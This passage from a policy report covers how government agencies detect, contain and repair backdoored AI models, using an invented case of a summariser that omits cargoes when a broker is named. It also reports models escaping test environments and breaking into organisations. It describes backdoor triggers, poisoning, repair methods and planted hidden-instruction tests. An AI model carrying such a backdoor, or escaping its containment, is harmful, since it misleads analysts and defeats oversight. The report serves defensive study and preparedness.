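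Others worry that the work will spread to domestic politics. In July 2026 Atlantico's *« Ingérences intérieures »* (2026) criticised a Senate report on "internal interference" and raised the question of whether opposing a government now counts as destabilising the country. Intelligence Online's *La création avortée d'un Viginum du ministère de l'intérieur sous Bruno Retailleau* (2026) reports that in mid-2025 Retailleau, then interior minister, had his staff work on a VIGINUM for his own ministry. The unit was never created, and Retailleau is now a candidate for president. If it had been, a politician preparing to run for office might have controlled a unit that monitored political debate.

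The EU has no equivalent of VIGINUM with powers over all its members. The EEAS monitors foreign campaigns and shares its findings with governments, while the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. EU governments can also freeze the assets of people and companies behind a campaign, who can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Sanctions target operators rather than European citizens' posts, which makes them easier to defend on free-speech grounds. Sanctions haven't stopped the Pravda network from publishing, because its operators are in Russian-controlled territory.

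## Responding to a corrupted model and returning it to service

Many organisations have rehearsed plans for ransomware or stolen passwords, but few have adapted them to AI, according to Hengesbaugh (2026) in *Thought for the week*. A ransomware plan has no steps for repairing a corrupted model or correcting answers that people have already relied on.

Suppose an agency's model has summarised 500 incoming reports every working day since March. In late November an analyst happens to read one of the original reports, which names a freight broker, and notices that the summary left out a ship's cargo. The analyst then finds two more summaries with the same omission, both of reports that name the same broker.

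### What the official guidance covers

The closest thing to an official procedure is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. That summer, several companies' models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the NSA (2026) also urges people who protect national security systems to adopt them.

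The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. If an agent acts on a prompt injection or a planted backdoor, the guidance counts the action as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction, and does not treat either as the primary cause of a control incident. The omitted cargoes would fall outside the definition if somebody planted the behaviour. But a team can rarely tell on the first day whether an attacker is involved, and most of the practices are useful either way.

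| Stage | Practices | Use when a model is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff readiness | Carries over, including limited access, a fast way to stop the model, and drills |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors | Carries over for agents, but a missing sentence in a summary sets off no alarm |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; shutting down the activity | Carries over, but the agency must also review past answers |
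| Recover | Checking and strengthening containment before restarting | Not enough, because containment does not remove a backdoor |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public | Carries over, but the agency may have to keep the trigger secret |

NIST plans to provide broader guidance by updating its general guide to incident response and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people that also covered attacks on AI systems. Until that guidance is out, agencies have to write much of the procedure themselves.

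### Deciding whether the alarm is real

Three bad summaries prove little, since every model leaves things out by accident. To test the suspicion, the team can take 40 past reports that mention both the broker and a cargo, copy each one, and replace the broker's name in the copy with another company's. It then runs all 80 reports through an isolated copy of the model. If the cargo is missing from 36 summaries of the originals and only two summaries of the altered copies, the broker's name is almost certainly causing the omissions.

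The team also has to find out which part of the system is at fault, and it can do this by changing one part at a time. It restores an earlier system prompt, then switches off retrieval, then loads earlier weights. If only the earlier weights stop the omissions, the fault is in the current weights. If removing a retrieved document stops them, the agency should delete the document and can probably keep the model.

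Comparing the running model's digest with the approved one helps to date the change. If they differ, somebody altered the model after approval. If they match, the fault was probably already in the file the agency approved.

None of this proves sabotage, because the model may have learned an accidental association with the broker's name, like the natural Trojans that TrojAI found. In either case, the agency should treat the model as corrupted and leave the question of motive open in its reports.

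The team should treat an alarm from a scanner with more caution, because most such alarms are false when backdoors are rare. If nobody has seen the model misbehave, the team should test it with the suspected trigger before taking it out of service.

### Stopping the model

The team can withdraw the model's permission to send or change anything and label new summaries as unverified before these tests finish, because both steps are easy to reverse. Once the tests confirm the fault, it stops the model, revokes its keys (the step that LiteLLM's developers missed) and blocks the other programs that call it.

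How quickly an organisation can respond depends on who is allowed to act. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026), CISA advises organisations to name the people who may act on each system during an incident, and to approve and test the containment steps in advance. The guidance concerns attackers who use AI agents to break into networks. Before issuing it, CISA had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations.

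That advice also applies to a corrupted model. An officer on duty at night should be able to stop the summariser without first finding a director. But Johnson reports that the October guidance calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to hear about the risks first. An agency can do both by letting the duty officer stop a model and allowing only a senior official to restart it.

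### Preserving the evidence

The team should copy a malfunctioning machine's memory before restarting it or switching it off, because either step may destroy the best evidence. If an attacker changed a weight in memory, as in *GPUHammer*, the file on disk is still correct, and a restart replaces the altered weight with the correct one. CISA recommends practising in advance how to collect memory captures, disk images and files.

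The team also saves the weights, the system prompt, the settings, any adapters, the retrieval store and the logs. It records a digest of each, seals one copy of the set and works only on another. Everyone who handles the sealed copy signs for it, because a court or a supplier may later dispute where a file came from. NIST's *Incident Response* page lists guidance on this chain of custody.

The agency will need the supplier's help, but the supplier may be at fault or have an intruder in its own network. It is therefore sensible to secure the evidence before contacting the supplier. This should delay contact by hours rather than weeks.

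### Finding the summaries and decisions that the backdoor affected

Under CISA's logging guidance, agencies consider whether they could use their logs during an attack (Zorz, 2026, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*). In the invented case, having the logs cuts the work from a year to a week.

Nine months is about 190 working days, so the model has written about 95,000 summaries. Suppose its version records show that the faulty weights arrived in an update at the start of June. The model has written about 63,000 summaries since then, and 1,000 of the reports it summarized in that time name the broker. Checking a summary against the original report takes about 15 minutes.

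| What the agency recorded | Summaries to review | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Only the summaries and the original reports, without dates or versions | 95,000 | About 15 people for a year |
| The model version behind each summary, but no searchable originals | 63,000 | About ten people for a year |
| The version and the searchable text of each original | 1,000 | About six people for a week |

In the first two rows, reviewers have to pull up each original by hand because they cannot search for the broker's name.

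The search should also include other spellings of the name and the broker's subsidiaries, since a backdoor often responds to inputs close to its trigger. The model may also have a second trigger. To look for one, the team can check a random sample of the other 62,000 summaries for omissions that share a name or subject. If a second trigger affected 310 of them, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 15, probably enough to reveal a pattern. If it affected only 20, the sample would contain about one, and reviewers would take it for an ordinary mistake.

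An unrelated model can summarise all 63,000 reports again, and software can then list the names and facts missing from the old summaries. These omissions aren't necessarily errors, since two uncorrupted models would also produce different summaries, so someone needs to check each one.

The team then traces where the bad summaries went. Of the 1,000, perhaps 900 left out a cargo, 60 of those ended up in finished assessments, and three of those assessments support a decision that somebody can still change. The reviewers should start with those three. Everyone who received an affected assessment, including foreign partners, needs a correction that states what was missing. Partners may have copied the error into their own reports.

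Bad summaries can also get into other AI systems. If the agency stored them for retrieval, it has to remove them from the store. If it used them to train another model, it has to test that model too.

### Working while the model is off

Meanwhile, 500 new reports arrive every day. If each takes ten minutes to read and summarise, a day's reports take 83 hours, which would need about 11 people. An agency that can spare four people gets through about 180 a day.

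The agency must therefore decide in advance which reports come first, such as those about current operations. The rest either wait or go to analysts in full, sorted by a simple keyword search. After two weeks the backlog would be about 3,200 reports, which a replacement model could summarise in a few hours.

A tested second model shortens the time without a summariser, but the agency should still be able to work without either model, in case the two share a weakness. It can practise by switching the summariser off for a day every few months and measuring how many reports staff get through. Analysts who have read only summaries for a year will probably be slower than the plan assumes. Every summary should link to the original report, so that an analyst can check an important claim without waiting for the review.

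### Methods of repair

TrojAI added the repair of models to its programme in 2022. To score a repair, the testers used a measure called fidelity, which Reese and colleagues define as

fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀ × *C*₁ / *C*₀

Here *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the attack's success rates before and after the repair, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a model that never had a backdoor, only the second fraction counts. An agency should ask for the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy as well as the score, since a repair can stop the attack but leave the model too inaccurate to use.

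#### Rejecting or cleaning inputs

One approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and blocks inputs that contain the trigger. As with altered pictures, a filter can disturb an input slightly and reject it if the model's response changes in an unusual way. In the invented case, a plain text search could find every report that names the broker and send it to a person. Filtering works only for triggers that the filter recognises, and the backdoor remains in the model.

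Cleaning tries to remove the trigger from the input and keep the rest. One TrojAI team blurred pictures, because many visual triggers consist of fine, sharp detail. The equivalent for text is to reword the report before the model reads it. That wouldn't help here, because any good rewording keeps the broker's name.

#### Changing the model

Pruning removes the internal units that respond most to the trigger, or that seem to have little other function. Further training on trusted examples is meant to overwrite the backdoor. A TrojAI method called SEAM first trains the model on random labels to erase both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its original task, then retrains it on that task with a small set of correctly labeled examples.

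Another TrojAI method corrects the model's internal activity while the model runs. A small helper network compares the activity caused by a suspect picture with that caused by 300 reference pictures. The helper can then reject the suspect picture or adjust the activity so that the model gives the right answer. The table compares this method with simple pruning on image classifiers.

| Method | Attack still succeeds | Accuracy of backdoored models on clean pictures | Accuracy of models that never had a backdoor | Fidelity |
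|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspect pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94 elsewhere in their report, which doesn't change the ranking. Pruning damaged healthy models, which is a good reason to confirm an alarm before attempting a repair. The helper's high score also depends on favourable conditions. Its makers trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and nobody has a comparable collection of large language models. In a related test with reference pictures of other subjects, the attack succeeded 29% of the time instead of 18%.

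The scores for language models were much worse. The best repair on the leaderboard shown in the report had a fidelity of 0.52, and the trigger still worked about 66% of the time afterwards. Another team got that down to 41%, but its models then scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing on a test with four options per question.

#### Safety training and later research

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues found that hidden behaviours in language models, known as backdoors, could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. But later experiments suggest that whether a backdoor can be trained away depends on the backdoor and on what the defender knows.

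Backdoors with longer triggers can be harder to remove by retraining. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo in which backdoors with short triggers had almost stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, while those with longer triggers survived several rounds.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a method for removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They gave an agent with 8 billion weights a backdoor that made it, for example, transfer money when it encountered an internet address in a certain range. They then planted a second backdoor and trained the agent to ignore it, hoping the original would disappear too.

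Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. Training the second backdoor away then brought the original attack's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. In agents with several original backdoors, up to four, planting another erased only about 36% of them. A repaired model behaved normally, but its internal activity still showed some traces of the original trigger. These backdoors came from fine-tuning a small model, and their makers had not designed them to withstand this treatment, so the results may overstate how well it would work against a state's backdoor.

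A defender who knows something about the trigger can remove a backdoor more precisely. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) finds that a backdoor can correspond to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Simply deleting that direction also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, because the two overlap. The researchers therefore edited the weights layer by layer while protecting the refusals. Across six attacks on two model families, this left the lowest attack success rate of any method they compared, and it completely stopped an attack that inserted malicious code.

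#### Why complete removal is unsolved

Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean. All the success rates above come from tests on triggers that the researchers planted themselves. An agency can test a repair only against the triggers it has found, and a language model accepts too many possible inputs to check them all for others. Most of the methods are rules of thumb that a determined attacker can study and work around. The few with mathematical guarantees, such as training with added noise, cover only limited kinds of attack.

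Retraining from clean data removes the cause if someone can find and delete the bad examples. Suppose a contractor produced the June update by fine-tuning a public model on 10,000 examples. A text search would quickly find the ones that name the broker, so the agency could delete those whose summaries omit a cargo and train again from the public model. Checking all 10,000 for other planted omissions, at 15 minutes each, would take ten people six or seven weeks. If the poison is in the public model's pre-training data, only the model's maker can retrain it. That would be enormously expensive, and the maker would first have to find perhaps a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions.

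### Going back, repairing or replacing

The agency's quickest option is to go back to the version from before June, since it has kept the file and its signature. The tests that confirmed the alarm already showed that the broker's name has no effect on the old weights. But the old version could have another backdoor, particularly if the same contractor worked on it, and it still has whatever problems the update was meant to fix.

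Repairing the model keeps the update's improvements, and knowing the trigger helps a great deal. But repair takes specialists and access to the weights, so an agency that uses a company's own service can't do it. The attacker may also have altered the model in other ways, so using a repaired model for important intelligence work is hard to justify if any alternative exists.

Replacing the model with one from a different supplier, built on a different base model, removes the most doubt about this particular attacker. The replacement may take a day if the agency has kept a backup running, or months if it has to start with procurement. The new model needs its own acceptance tests, because it may have faults that the old one didn't.

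In this case the agency should probably return to the earlier version for routine reports within a day or two, move the most sensitive ones to the backup model, and retrain the update from the public model after cleaning the contractor's data. If it had no backup and no earlier version, doing the sensitive reports by hand would be better than trusting a repaired model.

### Testing before the restart

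Whichever option the agency chooses, it repeats the full acceptance test and adds tests that include the trigger. If it repairs the model, the testers should withhold half of the known variants of the broker's name from the repair team. Otherwise the team may train the model to ignore only the phrases in the test.

If the model summarises 300 new reports that name the broker and omits no cargo, its failure rate on such reports is probably below 1%. About eight such reports arrive each day, so even a 1% rate would mean one summary with a missing cargo every two or three weeks. For the first month, staff should compare every summary that mentions the broker with its original and spot-check the rest.

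The team must also close the route by which the bad weights came in, or the next update may bring them back. The senior official who approves the restart should see the test results, the cause as far as anyone knows it, and a list of what the tests could not check.

### Reporting, and the people affected

Other agencies may be running the same file. If the agency sends them the file's digest, they can check within minutes whether they have the corrupted version, and the digest is of no use to an attacker. The agency should share the trigger privately with other users and the supplier before it publishes anything, because anyone who learns the trigger can use it against a corrupted model that is still running.

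American agencies also want victims of break-ins to report them sooner. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes the FBI's new six-step Countershift approach, which its director says is meant to streamline reporting and help organisations respond faster. A corrupted model may be the first sign of a wider intrusion, so the agency shouldn't wait to understand the backdoor before reporting it.

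Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October practices protect the organisations running the agents better than the people harmed, leaving victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does recommend coordinating with affected parties and giving outsiders a way to report incidents. But it is voluntary, so a victim whose network an agent has broken into can't insist on either.

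People harmed by a corrupted intelligence model are in an even weaker position, because they usually don't know that a model was involved. Suppose one of the three open decisions in the invented case is to refuse an export licence to one of the broker's competitors. The competitor cannot discover that a summary left out the broker's cargo and made the broker look safer by comparison. If secrecy prevents the agency from explaining this, the agency can at least ask the licensing office to reopen the case with the corrected assessment.

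## Which bodies should hold these capabilities, and how to judge them

One administrator with a free program can check a file's digest, but scanning a large model for backdoors takes specialists, expensive hardware and the supplier's cooperation, so it makes sense for each agency to do the simpler checks itself and share the rest. So far, governments have mostly given the work to whichever body already did something similar.

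### Who does what now

| American body | Role | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Protects AI in national security systems and at defence contractors | Outsiders can see little of its work |
| NIST's centre, CAISI (now CAISSI) | Tests American and foreign models | Developers take part voluntarily |
| CISA | Defends civilian federal networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure | It has lost about a third of its staff |
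| Treasury | Coordinates the use of AI to find and fix software flaws | It is new to the subject |
| Energy Department laboratories | Run supercomputers and classified facilities | They have no lead role in testing models |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates agencies and companies for the White House | It has no powers of its own in law |

Many of these roles come from two June 2026 documents, an executive order on AI security and NSPM-11, the memorandum that also tells agencies to rule out remote switches. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, explains how the order divides the testing of new models. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury build a secret test of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can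 choose to share these models with the government before release. As for NIST, the order requires only that the three agencies consult it.

OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluation. The NSA has cleared staff and knows which attacks foreign states are preparing. But it also breaks into foreign systems, so it may want to keep some flaws secret, and outsiders can't check results it doesn't publish. NIST's centre, CAISI, publishes many of its methods, though it can't publish tests based on secret intelligence. The two can work together, as they did in 2024, when CAISI's forerunner chaired a joint testing group that included the NSA, CISA and ten Energy Department laboratories.

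Britain also separates security advice from model testing. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations and helps them handle serious attacks. The AI Security Institute belongs to the science ministry and tests advanced models, mostly by agreement with their developers. Neither can forbid a company to release a model.

France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, belongs to the same secretariat as VIGINUM. That should make it easier to connect a false story with an attack on the chatbot that repeats it. The United States has had no public equivalent of VIGINUM since it closed most of its units for tracking foreign influence.

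### What NSPM-11 ordered, and by when

The White House memorandum gave agencies four tasks directly relevant to detecting corrupted models. The dates below count from its signing on 5 June 2026.

| Task | Responsible bodies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A plan for computing power, including an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget office | 3 September |
| Partnerships with companies to protect leading models | The Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA | 3 October |
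| A joint strategy for AI assurance, with baseline security practices | The Director of National Intelligence, the Defense Department and the NSA | 3 October |
| Standard methods for testing national security AI | The Defense Department, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |

Public information does not show whether the agencies met any of these deadlines. White House officials review the strategy and the test methods before publication, and some of the methods may stay classified, so the agencies could have finished both on time without announcing anything. The incident practices that the NSA issued with NIST and CISA in October cover only part of what a baseline would need.

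The test range is the least certain of the four. The plan was due in September, but the memorandum sets no date for opening the range and makes it depend on funding from Congress. The partnerships could include joint attack exercises, vetting of companies' staff and help securing data centres, but only with willing companies.

Congress could ask each responsible official to state publicly whether the required document exists and when the agency finished it. That would reveal nothing useful to an attacker but would show whether agencies buying AI under the memorandum have common tests.

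### The White House task force and its critics

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and one of its three vice chairs is Emil Michael, who made the Pentagon's technical case against Anthropic. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The group also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks.

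Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and other problems. These warnings would help agencies that use the same models. The task force's leaders have told companies they will not tolerate late reports, but a company that reports promptly may fear that officials will use the report against it in a contract dispute. Having Michael run the system may add to that fear. A rule against using prompt, honest reports this way would give companies a better reason to cooperate.

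The six companies that signed a White House accord in September agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are due by 31 January. These promises are voluntary, and as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December hiring deadline before its auditor has examined a model.

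Critics say the task force lacks expertise and leaves out CISA. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported both concerns the day after the announcement. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts warned that without CISA the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. CISA already works with the companies that run power grids and water systems, so their point is strong.

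The task force does not seem to have answered the critics directly. In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described a coordinated effort across government, but coordination alone doesn't give CISA a say in the task force's decisions. In the task force's defence, Clayton shares one working group with the National Cyber Director, and the June order gives CISA large responsibilities elsewhere.

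Including CISA would also not solve its staffing problem. Starks (2026) reports in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* that about 1,000 of its workers have left, and McKay (2026) reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that it has scaled back its help to infrastructure operators. The Brennan Center says a White House budget proposal would cut another $700 million. In that condition, CISA could still tell the task force what operators need, but it would struggle to carry out a new national programme.

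### Two sets of proposals

Banerjee and Aarne want to make leading models harder to corrupt. Hershkovitz, whose work had support from Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry, focuses more on people who must keep working after some corruption has got through. The ratings in the table are rough judgements, not figures from either report.

| Proposal | Cost | Staffing | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
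| Government-led attack exercises (Banerjee and Aarne) | High for a full training run, moderate for testing filters | Skilled attackers, who are scarce | Companies risk embarrassment |
| Voluntary NIST security standards (Banerjee and Aarne) | Low for government | A small expert team | Weak unless buyers require them |
| A centre for sharing threat information (Banerjee and Aarne) | Low to moderate | A permanent staff | Each company would rather receive reports than give them |
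| New research programmes (Banerjee and Aarne) | High, over several years | Three programme managers, plus outside teams | Good for researchers, but developers need not use the results |
| Provenance checks earlier in development (Hershkovitz) | High for developers | Suppliers' engineers | Developers pay while customers benefit |
| Exercises with analysts (Hershkovitz) | Low | A few hours of each analyst's time | Managers lose working time |
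| Planning for some poisoning (Hershkovitz) | Moderate, mainly for backups and drills | Mostly existing staff | Strong, since the agency suffers if it fails |

Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises in which intelligence agencies would test developers' networks while private security companies tried to poison the models. Poisoning a model that customers will use is unacceptable, and training a separate one of the same size for the exercise would be extremely expensive. A cheaper option would be to send harmless marked documents through a copy of the developer's data pipeline and count how many get past the filters, much as Graf and colleagues did with web comments. This would test the filters but not show how the documents that get through affect a model.

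A developer has little reason to meet voluntary standards if the damage falls mostly on others. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a poisoned coding model that puts flaws into software across the American economy for nine months. Its maker would lose customers, but banks, agencies and other companies would have to pay to rebuild their own systems. Agencies can give developers a reason by requiring the standards in contracts, though this works best when several suppliers want the business. It also gives agencies little leverage over the makers of free models, who may have no contract with them.

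Cybersecurity Dive quoted CISA's Nick Andersen as saying that a draft plan for the threat-sharing centre was already "working its way through" the government. Companies may hesitate to share details that could help a competitor or support a lawsuit. They also need to know which legal protections will apply, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information was close to expiring.

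The research proposal would cover detecting subversion, securing developers' infrastructure and limiting the harm a corrupted model can do. TrojAI's scanners are useful within limits, which is a good reason to support the proposal. But the programme never caught up with the size of the models agencies wanted to use, so a new one would need access to suppliers' models from the start.

Hershkovitz's call for earlier provenance checks fits well with the evidence on poisoning, because many faults that enter during training are hard to find afterwards. Only developers can do most of these checks, and complete records for older web text may be impossible to reconstruct. An agency could reasonably require full records for fine-tuning data now, and for pre-training data collected from a set date onward.

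Exercises with analysts take little enough staff time to start at once. An agency could give each of 200 analysts ten summaries, two of which leave out an important fact, and see who checks the originals before writing an assessment. At half a day per person, this would take 100 working days. If most analysts notice an omission only when a warning label prompts them to check, better training or a change to the software may protect the agency more than another scanner.

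Agencies should probably start with these exercises, backup plans and contract requirements, because none depends on a research breakthrough. These measures do more to reduce the harm from corrupted models than to find them, so agencies still need the attack exercises and research.

### What to do in-house and what to share

An agency should keep in-house the work that depends on its secrets or its authority. Its staff know which omissions in a report would be dangerous, and they can write tests based on classified files. They should also control permissions, keep logs, approve updates and decide when to stop a model. A contractor can operate some of these systems, but an official must remain responsible for the decisions.

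Suppliers have to check pre-training data, protect their training machines and sign releases, because agencies seldom have the necessary access. Only the supplier can retrain a closed model. Its contract should require it to keep evidence, answer questions during an incident and let outside testers examine the model.

Scanning and deep audits suit a shared team. If 20 agencies each hired four specialists, many of the 80 would scan the same few models. One team of 15 could scan each model once and send every agency the result, along with the digest of the file it scanned. Each agency would still test its own configuration. A shared team's mistake would affect all 20 agencies, so a second team should repeat a sample of its work.

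Governments can't easily hire even 15 such people. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) says that keeping hundreds of specialists at market salaries would be too expensive, and probably impossible under federal pay limits. NSPM-11 orders a reserve of outside experts for this reason. ARI's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* interprets the order as an admission that government can't permanently employ everyone it would need in a crisis.

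A reserve could help with a rare emergency, but not with weekly scans. Its members would need security clearances before one began. Many would presumably work for AI companies, so the government should not ask them to investigate their own employer or its main competitor.

#### When a supplier checks itself

A supplier's own tests are useful because its staff know the model best and can fix faults early. But the supplier loses money if the model fails, and it chooses which results to publish. DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro were much more favourable than CAISI's, and most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* did far worse against outside attackers than in their developers' own tests. A developer can get such results without being dishonest, simply by testing the things it has already learned to do well.

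An outside auditor helps only partly, because one who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The customer could choose the auditor from an approved list, pay through a common fund and receive the report at the same time as the supplier. The contract should also guarantee access to the weights and training data, since the one team without them in Marks and colleagues' exercise missed the hidden objective. Even an independent auditor's pass might mean little if the auditor had no more access than that team.

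Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, expects the six companies in the White House accord to form a self-regulatory body. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he argues that nobody will trust them if they define safety and judge their own compliance. He proposes that a national laboratory such as Sandia, or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, represent the government's security needs. Both institutions have relevant experience. He would also admit companies that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups as members. An adviser that companies can ignore would not remove the conflict of interest, so Nguyen would let these members object publicly or appeal to a government overseer.

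Government testers have conflicts of interest too. The office that chose a model wants it to pass, and a commerce department that promotes American companies may be inclined to find faults in Chinese models. Testers should report to someone outside the office that chose the model, and a second body should be able to repeat their tests.

### Testing readiness without warning

An agency can find out how well its people and tools work together by planting known faults. A small group of controllers, who do not answer to the offices under test, runs the exercise:

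1. They prepare backdoored models, documents with hidden instructions, and synthetic clips, and seal a list of them with their digests.
2. They mix these items with clean ones and feed them into ordinary work without telling the staff.
3. They record when somebody first raises an alarm, when somebody acts on it, and when normal work resumes.
4. Afterwards they remove every planted item, check the removal against the list and tell the staff what happened.

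The planted faults must be harmless. The controllers can hide an instruction to send a meaningless file to an address they own. They can plant a clip of an invented official, but a controller must step in before anyone acts on it or passes it to another agency. To test recovery, they can install a summariser that leaves out the cargoes of one invented broker, then insert invented reports about that broker. The summaries of real reports stay accurate.

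The people who make the faults should not have built the scanners, or the exercise will mostly contain attacks the scanners can already find. The controllers should also vary the dates and methods, since staff soon learn to recognise an annual test.

This invented scorecard covers one year. Time to detection starts when the controllers plant the item, and its median includes items nobody found. Time to recovery starts at detection.

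| Planted fault | Found | False alarms | Median time to detection | Median time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models submitted for approval | 4 of 10 | 2 of 40 clean models | None, as staff missed more than half | Not in use |
| Documents with hidden instructions | 51 of 60 | 25 a day | 5 minutes | 3 hours |
| Synthetic clips | 12 of 20 | 15 of 500 real clips | 5 hours | 1 day |
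| Corrupted summariser | 1 of 1 | – | 11 working days | 4 working days |

The second row looks best, but staff were much worse at detecting omissions than its average suggests. They found all 50 hidden instructions that told the assistant to send or change something, but only one of the 10 that told it to leave out a fact. The agency should next spend money on comparing summaries with originals, not on improving a 5-minute response to forbidden tool calls. It also has to consider whether staff can check 25 false alarms a day, which would take about four hours at ten minutes each.

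The result for backdoored models is poor and very uncertain, because the test included only ten of them. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If staff found six next year, the improvement could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 40% to 60%, the agency would need about 100 backdoored models in each year's test. Few agencies could build that many large models, so the shared team should build a common secret set and replace part of it every year.

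For the clips, 12 of 27 alarms were right, but only because the controllers planted so many fakes. If one clip in 1,000 were synthetic, about one in 50 alarms would be right for a team with the same error rates. Five hours is also far too slow for a commander who needs an answer within an hour.

The last row describes a single event, so it shows where the time went in that case but not how long such cases usually take. At 500 reports a day, the summariser would have processed 5,500 before anyone noticed, and in a real attack staff would have to work out which summaries were wrong. If two of the four recovery days were spent waiting for an official who could approve the restart, the agency can avoid that delay by naming a deputy.

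Managers should not combine the scorecard into one number or reward staff only for the share of faults found. A team could find every planted fault by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. The agency should set a minimum standard for each measure before the exercise and give the full results to a body outside its management, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee. It should keep the details of missed attacks secret until it has fixed the weaknesses, and then plant similar faults again.
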